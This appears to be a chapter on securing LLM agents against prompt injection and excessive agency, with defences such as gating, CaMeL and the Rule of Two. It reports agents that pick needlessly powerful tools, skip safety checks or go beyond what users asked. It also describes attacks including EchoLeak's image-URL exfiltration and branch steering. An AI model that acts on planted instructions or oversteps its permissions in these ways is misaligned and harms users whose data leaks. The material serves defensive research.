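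### Excessive agency

OWASP, an open community of security specialists known for its ranked lists of software risks, says a system has "excessive agency" if it can do damage when its language model produces a bad output. The bad output can have any cause, from a planted instruction to an ordinary mistake. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the problem to excessive functions, permissions or autonomy.

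OWASP gives an example similar to the mailbox assistant. A developer wants an assistant that summarises incoming mail, but picks a plugin that can also send mail. An attacker's email then gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could have prevented this by using a plugin that only reads mail (fewer functions), by signing in to the mail service with read-only access (fewer permissions), or by making the user press "send" on each message (less autonomy). OWASP also suggests limiting how many emails the assistant can send in a given time, which would reduce the damage but not prevent it.

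Excessive agency was sixth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. In the 2026 edition it is third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. For the new edition, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, which supports the project, says the experts' ranking and the incident data match most clearly on excessive agency. Like other incident counts, the ranking doesn't show how likely an incident is.

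### Removing tools, narrowing credentials and sandboxing

Removing send_mail from the assistant means the developer's program no longer runs calls to it. Leaving the tool's description out of the model's input may not be enough, because the model can still write a call to a tool that isn't described there, and a program that doesn't check for such calls might run it.

Narrowing an assistant's credentials makes the system that receives the call enforce the restriction. If the assistant signs in to the mail server with read-only access, the server rejects any request to send mail, whichever tool makes it. This matters when tools overlap. An assistant without the send_mail tool could still send mail from a command line if its credentials allowed it. For this reason, OWASP recommends enforcing such limits in the receiving system instead of relying on a language model to decide what it may do.

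A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a tool's code can reach. It suits a command line, whose uses are too varied for a developer to list and approve. It does little to protect send_mail, because that tool must connect to the mail server to work and may still send the wrong thing over that connection.

### Picking tools for each request

AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, included an early defence called a "tool filter". Before the agent reads any untrusted content, the model picks the tools that the user's request seems to need, and the program withholds the rest. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from roughly half to 7.5%. Many of the user's tasks only required reading, while the attacks needed a tool that changed something.

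The filter can't help when the task and the attack need the same tools, which was true of 17% of AgentDojo's test cases. Suppose the employee in purchasing asks the assistant to check whether Hartmann has confirmed Thursday's delivery and to tell the warehouse. The filter would keep search_mail, read_mail and send_mail and drop read_file. The competitor's planted email could no longer get the assistant to read the price list on the company drive, but it could still get the assistant to forward other messages from the mailbox.

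The filter also depends on knowing the steps beforehand. If an employee writes "do what Maria asks in her last email", the model can't tell which tools it needs until it has read the email. By then it has also read any instructions that an attacker planted there.

### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

A later method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, chooses the tools again before every step. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* sets out the procedure:

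1. Developers give each tool a risk weight. Tools that only read get 0, tools that make reversible changes get 1, and tools with irreversible or externally visible effects get 4, as do those that transfer money. A borderline tool gets the higher weight.
2. Developers record what each tool needs and what it produces. They also give every tool with a weight above 0 an authorization condition, which is a fact that the system must have on record before the agent may use the tool. For send_mail, the condition might be that the employee has confirmed the recipient.
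3. Before each step, a program searches for the best sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the goal. It gives each sequence a score, the number of tools plus λ times their total risk weight, and picks the lowest.
4. The program shows the model only the next tool or tools in that sequence, leaving out any that still lack authorization.
5. If this leaves no tools, the program offers the least risky one that could supply the missing authorization, such as a tool that asks the employee to confirm the recipient. If there isn't one, it stops and asks for help.

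The constant λ sets how many extra steps the program will take to avoid a risky tool. At the default value of 2, a single high-risk tool scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. A sequence of four harmless tools scores 4, so the program chooses the sequence. If λ is 0.5, the high-risk tool scores 3 and the program picks it instead.

The method also accepts authorizations only from trusted sources, such as the employee's own confirmation or a check that the company controls. A tool that brings in text from emails, files or web pages must never record an authorization based on that text, so a claim in the competitor's email that the employee has approved a recipient doesn't authorize anything.

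### The mailbox before and after gating

The method measures exposure at a given step in two ways, by counting the visible tools with a weight above 0 and by adding up their weights. Suppose an employee asks the mailbox assistant to summarise one message. With all six tools visible, the count is 2 and the total weight is 8, because the two risky tools, send_mail and delete_mail, each have a weight of 4. The task needs only read_mail, so both measures are 0 after gating.

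Neither measure counts fetch_page, which gets a weight of 0 because it appears only to read, although it can also send data out. This makes no difference for the plain summary, because gating hides every tool the task doesn't need. But if the employee asks for a summary of an article linked in the message, the assistant needs fetch_page and gets it without any authorization. Both measures would still be zero, even though data could leave the company.

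A careful developer might give fetch_page a weight of 4, because the paper's criteria include whether an effect is visible from outside, and a website's owner can see which addresses visitors request. OWASP is stricter and lists fetching a URL and running shell commands as open-ended functions to avoid where possible.

### What the test of gating found

The researchers tested gating on 182 office tasks with a library of 100 tools. For the attacks they used a simple program in place of a language model. It called the tool that the attacker wanted whenever that tool was visible, so no real model could have resisted less. They compared five ways of choosing which tools to show:

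| Tools that the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Total weight per step | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 95.00 | 100% |
| The ten whose descriptions best matched the request | 2.66 | 7.77 | 100% |
| Those that could run in the current state | 1.51 | 4.74 | 75% |
| The next ones in the shortest sequence | 0.20 | 0.45 | 25% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0% |

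Matching descriptions to the request removed about 90% of the risky tools but stopped no attacks, because the tools the attacker wanted were among those left. Gating left almost as many risky tools visible as the shortest-sequence method, yet it cut successful attacks from 25% to zero. An attack's success depended on whether the attacker's tool was visible when the planted text arrived, and the average number of visible tools is a poor measure of that.

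Gating blocked no tasks at the default setting, but with λ at 0.5 it blocked half of the tasks that required an authorized action. The program kept choosing a one-step shortcut that nobody had authorized, and then did not show the agent the tool.

The researchers also ran 80 of the tasks on seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. Every model called the attacker's tool in exactly 25% of trials under the shortest-sequence method and in none under gating. The results were probably identical more because of the test's design than because of the models. The shortest-sequence method exposed the attacker's tool in 20 of the 80 tasks, and the researchers forced the model to call one of the offered tools where the provider allowed it.

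The attack success rate of zero follows almost directly from the design, since an attack can't use a tool that the program refuses to run. The rate stays at zero only if attackers can't forge an authorization. When the researchers let planted text record an authorization, the rate rose to 25% across 240 trials. It presumably rose no further because the program still hid tools that the task didn't need.

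Forgery may be easier than the rule suggests. In the benchmark, opening an email can be enough to confirm a recipient, because the address comes from verified metadata rather than the message text. But a competitor who writes to the company also has a genuine address. If the employee asks the assistant to answer the latest message about Hartmann, opening the competitor's email could unlock send_mail. The method doesn't check what the model then writes, or to whom. Asking the employee to confirm the recipient would be safer, but it would bring back the approval prompt.

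The researchers wrote the tasks, the weights and the attacks themselves, and didn't test the method on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo. They also gave the program each task's goal in a form it could use. A real deployment would have to turn an employee's free-form request into such a goal, probably with another language model, and a mistake there could give the agent the wrong tools or withhold ones it needs.

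### Banning one dangerous tool

A simpler policy is to always ban the most dangerous tool. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that help run computer networks. The agents had six tools, ranging from one that reads logs to one that changes a device's configuration. The attacks were in the tickets, alerts and chat messages the agents had to read, and many falsely claimed that a manager or supplier had approved a change.

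Without any defence, three small open models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attacks. Warnings in the prompt reduced this to between 18% and 26%, depending on the wording and layout. A fixed allowlist that excluded the configuration tool reduced it to 5%.

The allowlist stopped every attempt to change an access list, the rules for which traffic a network device lets through. Without the allowlist, 83% of those attacks succeeded. But the agents could still use a tool that looks up the network's internal layout, so attacks meant to expose sensitive information succeeded 100% of the time with or without the allowlist. That figure comes from only 12 cases (four scenarios on three models). Shayoni and colleagues also counted the look-up itself as a security failure and didn't test whether the information reached an attacker.

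In another 30 cases, the organisation had properly approved a configuration change, but the allowlist blocked all 30 changes. An evaluation that included only attacks would not have shown this.

Shayoni and colleagues got better results from a program that compared each proposed change with the organisation's records. It allowed a change only if the tool, device, exact configuration and time all matched an approved request. No unsafe action got through in 240 attacks, and all 30 legitimate changes went ahead. In a separate test of 90 requests with one or two wrong details, the program rejected them all.

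Like gating, this check fails if an attacker can alter the records, but it covers the arguments of a call as well as the choice of tool. A similar check for the mailbox could let the assistant send delivery notes only to the warehouse's address, which would stop it from emailing the price list to a competitor. The company would need a reliable record of who may receive what, and few companies have one for everyday email.

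### Agents that choose needlessly powerful tools

If an agent has both a narrow tool and a powerful one, the model decides which to use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests this choice. It has 544 scenarios, each with three weaker and three more powerful tools, and any of the six can do the job. For example, an agent answering a question about a meeting can use a tool that reads the calendar or one that opens the user's whole workspace, including mail and files.

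Six of the 11 models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios, none of which involved an attacker. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. The most common excesses were using administrator rights and skipping safety checks.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers made the weaker tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, compared with 13 after trying one weaker tool and 35 after trying two. Some of this is understandable, since a person whose usual tool had failed twice might also try something else. The benchmark still counts these choices as excessive because at least one suitable weaker tool remained untried.

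Training one small model to refuse harmful requests reduced its score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer weaker tools helped, but less once those tools began to fail. Yang and colleagues had more success training models to retry or switch to another weak tool before using a powerful one. This reduced Qwen3-8B's use of needlessly powerful tools to 27.0%, with little loss on general tests.

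Even after that training, the model used more power than it needed in more than a quarter of the scenarios. A deployer who removes the powerful tool, or withholds the credentials it requires, doesn't have to rely on the model's choice. But the agent then gets stuck if the weaker tools really do stop working.

### How well people review permission prompts

Asking for approval lets the agent keep a powerful tool but makes a person responsible for each use. This works only if that person notices the dangerous requests. Anthropic earlier reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

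Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

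The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what, and they were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Someone with valuable files to lose might pay more attention. Even so, the testers' review was too unreliable for a company to count on an approval prompt to stop an attack.

People may do better when they review something larger than a single command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But they may reject many plans because they want the work done differently, so the difference doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in a plan.

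A company can also ask for approval less often. At Composio's ratio for email, only about 22 in every 1,000 calls by the mailbox assistant would change anything. If employees must approve only emails to outside addresses, they will see even fewer prompts, and a recipient's address is easier to judge than a shell command. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts alone won't make people reliable. An attacker might also use an address that looks like a supplier's.

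### Automated reviewers

Experienced users of Claude Code often turn on automatic approval instead of approving each command, and interrupt the agent if it goes off track. Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second language model acts as a classifier and labels each of the agent's riskier actions "allow" or "block".

The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the results of earlier calls, where planted text would usually appear, and the agent's own explanations, which might persuade the reviewer to allow something dangerous. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send a password file to an outside address. The reviewer never reads the page, but can see that the user didn't ask for the transfer. Removing this text also means the reviewer sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job it is trying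 to cancel.

The review has two stages. A quick check blocks anything suspicious, and a slower check with written reasoning then reconsiders what the first one blocked. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also let more dangerous actions through, which is the same trade-off as in the phishing filter's threshold. In 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

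In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might mistake a request to clean up a proposed code change for permission to overwrite the project's history.

In the experiment with paid testers, the automated reviewer did far better than people, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. People caught only 6 of the commands it missed, so requiring human approval as well would have interrupted the work and raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

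Evidence from real use is weaker. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from those who don't.

Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 720 prompt-injection attacks on each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence that the reviewer helped, because the average success rate was only 0.09% when Claude models ran with neither the reviewer nor permission prompts. OpenAI's automated reviewer had a clearer effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks had been designed for an older Claude model, so attackers who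 adapted to either product would probably succeed more often.

Automated review takes less of a toll than asking for human attention. Each review uses a small amount of extra computation, and Anthropic no longer charges most subscribers for it. When a reviewer wrongly refuses an action, the agent usually finds another way to proceed, and after three refusals in a row it asks the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

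### What sandboxes prevent and cost

A sandbox limits what an agent can do without anyone having to judge individual commands. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change files in the project folder but blocks network access by default. Because the agent can do less harm there, it needs to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84% fewer permission prompts in internal use.

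Limits on an agent's network and file access still work when the user has unknowingly asked for something harmful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that hid instructions to steal credentials among ordinary tasks. The agent stole the credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. A reviewer that compares actions with the user's request is of little use here, because the request contained the attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the network and on which files the agent could read would reliably have stopped it.

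Stronger isolation usually makes the agent less useful or harder to run. In the ordinary chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, where it can do very little damage but can't reach the files on the user's computer. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, needs some of those files, so Anthropic put it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user selects.

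When the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, the product stopped working if the machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Business customers also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

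A sandbox may also restrict only some of an agent's tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, while file tools and MCP servers still run directly on the user's computer. If a sandbox allows network access, the agent can leak anything it can read.

Claude Cowork had a flaw of this kind. Its sandbox blocked most internet addresses but had to allow Anthropic's own, since the product can't work without them. A security researcher showed that instructions planted in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it checked only the destination address, which was permitted. Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a program that also checks whose account each request uses.

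## Harm from combinations of permitted actions

The upload from Claude Cowork combined reading the user's files with contacting Anthropic's own servers, both of which Anthropic had deliberately allowed. The mailbox assistant has a similar weakness, because read_file and fetch_page are each harmless alone but together can send the supplier price list out in a web address. Someone who reviews tools one at a time would probably approve both.

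To steal data, an outsider needs the assistant to take in their text, open something private and send data out. None of the six tools does all three, but search_mail, read_mail and read_file can each do the first two, and fetch_page and send_mail can each do the third. So 6 of the 15 possible pairs of tools are enough for a theft. If employees could switch each tool on or off, 42 of the 64 possible selections would include at least one of these pairs.

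### The lethal trifecta

The best-known name for this combination is the "lethal trifecta", from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent has the trifecta if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send that data to the outside world.

Willison thinks MCP makes the problem worse because it encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers. A supplier can secure its own product but can't know what else the user will connect to the agent. A single connection can also create the problem. GitHub's MCP server could read both private code and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes.

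According to Willison, vendors usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave. This is often the least disruptive choice, because an email assistant that can't read private data or outsiders' messages has little left to do. But finding every route is hard. A tool can leak data by calling another company's service, loading an image or giving the user a link to click.

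Some newer models resisted more than 99% of attacks in certain tests, so Willison's claim that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent with all three ingredients of the trifecta is too strong for them. But the trifecta describes what an attacker could do after getting past the model, and a more resistant model only makes getting past it less likely. Willison considers a filter that stops 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, and advises users who combine their own tools to avoid the trifecta entirely.

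### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

A new session starts with an empty context, so it contains no text planted in the previous one. If a task needs all three properties in the same session, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check.

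Meta's main example is an email assistant much like the company's. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real mailboxes, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Only the last suits the employee in purchasing, because Hartmann is an outsider and the question is about a real delivery. If the warehouse were listed as a trusted recipient, the assistant could still notify it without asking.

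Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because it also covers the ability to change things, whereas the trifecta deals only with stolen data. For the mailbox assistant, the broader rule adds delete_mail to the tools that can complete an attack and raises the number of dangerous pairs from six to nine.

Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration partway through a session. For example, it could research a topic on the open web and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. It must not get that ability back in the same session, because any text planted on the web pages is still in the model's input.

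### Damage without a leak, and agents that pass on messages

A tenth pair, fetch_page and delete_mail, is harder to judge. Text planted in a web page could get the assistant to delete an employee's messages. The assistant would read nothing private, so it wouldn't have the trifecta. The pair breaks Meta's rule only if deleting mail counts as access to a sensitive system. It should count, because the employee needs those messages, but a developer who thinks only about secrecy could easily miss this.

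An agent can satisfy the rule and still do harm. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that can browse any site and fill in forms but has no private data beyond the user's request. Planted text could make it post spam. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent spam, ordinary mistakes or misinformation in an agent's answer. It presents the rule as protection against the most serious results of prompt injection.

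Suppose the company splits its assistant into two agents. One, the reader, can open mail from outsiders and the company's private files, but can't send or change anything. The other, the clerk, can open private files and send mail, but takes instructions only from employees and the reader. Each agent has only two of the three properties. But if the reader's summary repeats a request the competitor planted, the clerk receives it from a source the company trusts and may email the competitor the price list.

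The company could fix this by applying the rule to both agents together, or by treating the reader's summaries as untrustworthy. Either way, the two agents together have all three properties and need supervision. Human approval is weak supervision, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed. Meta also warns that a user may approve a request without reading it.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found the same kind of combination in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail and company files to answer questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack, which exploits a flaw of the same name. A list of Copilot's tools would have looked reassuring, because Copilot couldn't send email on its own.

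The EchoLeak attack began with an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence. It sat in an employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about something the email mentioned. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives staff onboarding as an example. Copilot's search then put the email into the model's input alongside internal data. Text planted in the email led the model to include an image in its answer, with some of that data in the image's web address. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, and the request carried the data to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

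Microsoft had a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of approved addresses from which the software could load images. The researchers got past all three. None of these safeguards tracked where the data in the image's address had come from.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. It knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a commercial product, but Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of attacks already found in a dozen products. EchoLeak was more serious than many of those because the victim didn't have to click a link.

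According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 ("high"). The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. A crafted email could get the agent to find private messages and visit a web address that contained their contents. The request came from the research service, not the user's computer, so the user's employer might have had no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence that anyone used it against the public.

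### Labels that follow the data

Meta's rule restricts a whole session. Once the mailbox assistant has read Hartmann's email and a private file, it needs supervision to send anything to an outsider, even a thank-you note. Information-flow control is more precise because it checks the data the assistant is about to send.

Each piece of data gets two labels. One records who may read it, and the other records whether it came from a trusted source. If a program combines data a and b, the result gets these labels:

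readers(a, b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

trusted(a, b) = trusted(a) and trusted(b)

For example, suppose only the purchasing team may read the price list, while both the team and Hartmann may read an email that Hartmann sent. Only the team may then read a comparison of the list and the email, and the comparison is untrusted because part of it came from outside. Before each call, a program checks that everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it. When the assistant calls fetch_page, the website's owner receives the address, so this check prevents the assistant from putting prices in the address. Both tools remain available for other uses.

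*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces this approach to computer security research from the 1970s. The paper describes several systems that apply the approach to agents, including Fides, which labels data for secrecy and trust, and Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced the arguments of sensitive calls.

Language models make the labels hard to use. In ordinary software, a programmer can see which values go into a calculation, but any part of a language model's input may affect any word of its output. The only safe choice is to give the whole output the strictest labels of anything in the input. Once the input includes an email from an outsider, everything the model writes is labeled untrusted, including its choice of the next tool.

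*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) addresses this by limiting what an agent can do after it reads untrusted input. Its patterns share the principle that this input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. An email assistant could meet this condition by choosing all its actions before it opens any messages, or by passing the messages to a separate model that has no tools.

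### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does both and adds labels. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) traces CaMeL's structure to Willison's 2023 proposal for an agent with two language models, where one plans the work and never receives untrusted content, while the other reads that content but can't call any tools.

Suppose the employee asks again whether Hartmann has confirmed Thursday's delivery, and wants the warehouse to know if so. The planning model writes a short program, which in simplified form might look like this:

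```
messages = search_mail("Hartmann delivery")
text = read_mail(messages[0])
answer = reading_model("Does this confirm Thursday? yes/no", text)
if answer == "yes":
    send_mail(WAREHOUSE, "Hartmann has confirmed Thursday.")
```

CaMeL then handles the request as follows:

1. The planning model receives only the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It finishes the program before anyone opens an email.
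2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores each result under a name such as `text`, together with labels that record its source and who may read it.
3. The reading model receives the email and the question. Its answer inherits the labels of the email.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against the company's policy, and refuses the call if they break it.

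If the competitor sent the newest message and asked for the price list in it, the reading model may well obey. But that model can only return text, and the program never calls read_file, so the price list stays on the company drive. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that planted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new one.

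The labels are needed when the program already contains every call the attacker needs. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the price list to the address in Hartmann's latest email. The program must call both read_file and send_mail, so the competitor only has to supply the address. The label on that address marks it as coming from an outsider's message, so the company's policy can make the interpreter refuse the call or ask the employee.

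CaMeL doesn't prevent false information from causing harm. If a forged message confirms Thursday, the program will send the warehouse a false notice, and nothing in the policy would block it.

### What a proof of security covers

To prove that an agent is secure, researchers first have to define which results are acceptable. They can write this as a condition φ(request, context, result), which is true if the result is acceptable for that request in that context. The attacker can write part of the context, and wins if φ is false.

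The condition has two parts, because an acceptable result must be both useful and harmless:

φ = φ(useful) ∧ φ(harmless)

A language model can propose plans intended to be useful, and a separate checker can reject any that aren't harmless. If the system runs only the plans that the checker accepts, and the checker is right, the system can be harmless even when the model is unreliable. The model has to write its plans in a form that the checker can analyse, and a short program is easier to analyse than free text.

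Nobody can write φ as a program for ordinary office work. No formula determines whether an email was the one the employee wanted, and planted text may also manipulate a checker that uses a language model to decide. Researchers therefore prove narrower statements, such as that planted text can't add a tool call, or that private data can't reach someone without permission to read it.

Even the narrow guarantees depend on correct software. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a criticism by Garby and colleagues (2026) that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influences. For example, a program might set `urgent` to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email calls the delivery urgent. If the email doesn't, `urgent` stays "no" and keeps its label, "trusted", although its value now depends on what an outsider wrote.

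### Protected agents can still pass on an attack

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether several agents are secure together if CaMeL protects each of them separately. One agent could query a database, another could send email and Slack messages, and a third coordinated the work. The user asked the agents to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

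The coordinating agent's planning model never received the planted text, but its program inserted the summary containing that text into a sentence asking the messaging agent to send the summary to Julie. The messaging agent treated the whole sentence as a trusted request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step to email the outsider. The reader and the clerk failed in the same way, but here a far stricter design protected each agent.

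Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any system of this kind with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data has this problem, provided that users can ask for any combination of the tools. This is because some request will always make one agent's instructions depend on data that another agent has read, and that data may contain an attack. The result doesn't imply that attackers will often succeed, since many requests never create this dependence.

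The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter refuses to run a call if any of the instructions came from a tool's output. The receiving agent's program can use the data, but its planning model can't see it. For example, the coordinating agent would ask the messaging agent to "send the attached summary to Julie" and would attach the summary as data.

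### What the protection costs

To measure the effect on attacks, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the AgentDojo benchmark by dividing its tools among several agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up, with these success rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
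| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In AssetOpsBench, a coordinating agent and four specialised agents answer questions about industrial equipment. The evaluation of usefulness covered the 112 tasks that could be completed as written. Using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest.

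*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is more favourable to the original CaMeL, reporting that it stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. CaMeL is probably less suited to AssetOpsBench, because the benchmark's agents have to pass more work to one another. CaMeL also needs better documentation than an ordinary agent. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing that output, so developers must describe the format of every output in advance.

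On these figures, CaMeL seems not worth using with GPT-5.5, since the model completed many fewer tasks with it and it stopped no attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But the benchmark used known attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger ones might succeed against GPT-5.5. With CaMeL, even a cleverly worded email can't add a call to the program. A company with a strong model therefore has to decide how many completed tasks it would give up for this guarantee, and will probably give up more when the agent can reach payroll files than when it only schedules meetings.

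These results measure the fixed plan without the labels, because the researchers switched off CaMeL's policies on data. Any policy they chose would have affected the scores. A company that switched the policies on would prevent more kinds of theft but would probably also block more legitimate requests.

CaMeL takes longer to run, too. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than defences that only filter text or add warnings to the prompt.

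### Plans for a screen that the planner can't see

A fixed plan is harder to write for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the windows, buttons and pop-ups that will appear are unknown when the plan is written. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write branches for many possibilities in advance. A quarantined model checks the screen for conditions such as an open login page, and the program then follows the matching branch. These plans had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with about 5 and 4 in plans for AgentDojo.

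Foerster and colleagues report that the design kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. They measured this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the protection, and counted a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the protected agent completed 28%. The lower figure is closer to everyday use, because someone who wants a file renamed can't usually let an agent try five times and keep the best result.

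Attackers can also manipulate which branch of a plan an agent follows. Most plans for browsing include a step that closes cookie notices, because many websites display them. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. The program did only what the planner had written, but the screen-reading model had misidentified the button. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped only some versions of the attack, and a second model couldn't reliably tell false notices from real ones.

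Labels are less useful for an agent that clicks on a screen than for one that uses a mailbox. A policy can check the recipient of send_mail, but a click at a given point could close a window or transfer money, depending on what is displayed there.

Foerster and colleagues also adapted Fides, in which the planner chooses one action at a time without seeing the tools' output. The adapted version completed about as many tasks as CaMeL when each got five attempts. But it used 29.6 times as much text as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL, because its planner had to reprocess the whole history at every step.

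*SPA* (2026) applies a similar design to agents that save results from one request and use them in another. A plan that combines a private report with results from an open search counts as untrusted, even if the report came from a trusted source.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of the tasks that failed under CaMeL failed because the agent had to commit to a plan too early. When information turns out to be missing, an ordinary agent can call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already provided for that case.

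Sometimes the agent doesn't notice the problem. In several trials, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The coordinating agent's program didn't check for this, so it continued with the wrong data.

Foerster and colleagues think many tasks depend less on what the agent reads than they appear to, because a good planner can prepare for the common cases. This is plausible for the healthcare agent, whose steps are always the same, but less so for the ServiceNow agent that had to learn from error messages how to order an iPad. If each of ten steps could turn out in three ways that all required different follow-ups, a complete plan would need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. Many paths would share steps in practice, but the planner would still have to anticipate every outcome.

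Some requests, such as "do what Maria asks in her last email", tell the planner almost nothing about the task. The planner could write a program for every task Maria might plausibly set, but an attacker who replaced her email with their own could then choose which of those programs runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

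The assistant could instead show the employee a summary of Maria's request and ask for permission to plan from it. The employee would then have to notice anything suspicious, and might approve the request carelessly, as with other prompts. The company could also label Maria's messages as trusted so that the planner may read them. This would suit a colleague who often delegates work by email, but anyone who broke into Maria's account could then control the assistant's plans, as could an outsider whose text she forwarded without reading closely.
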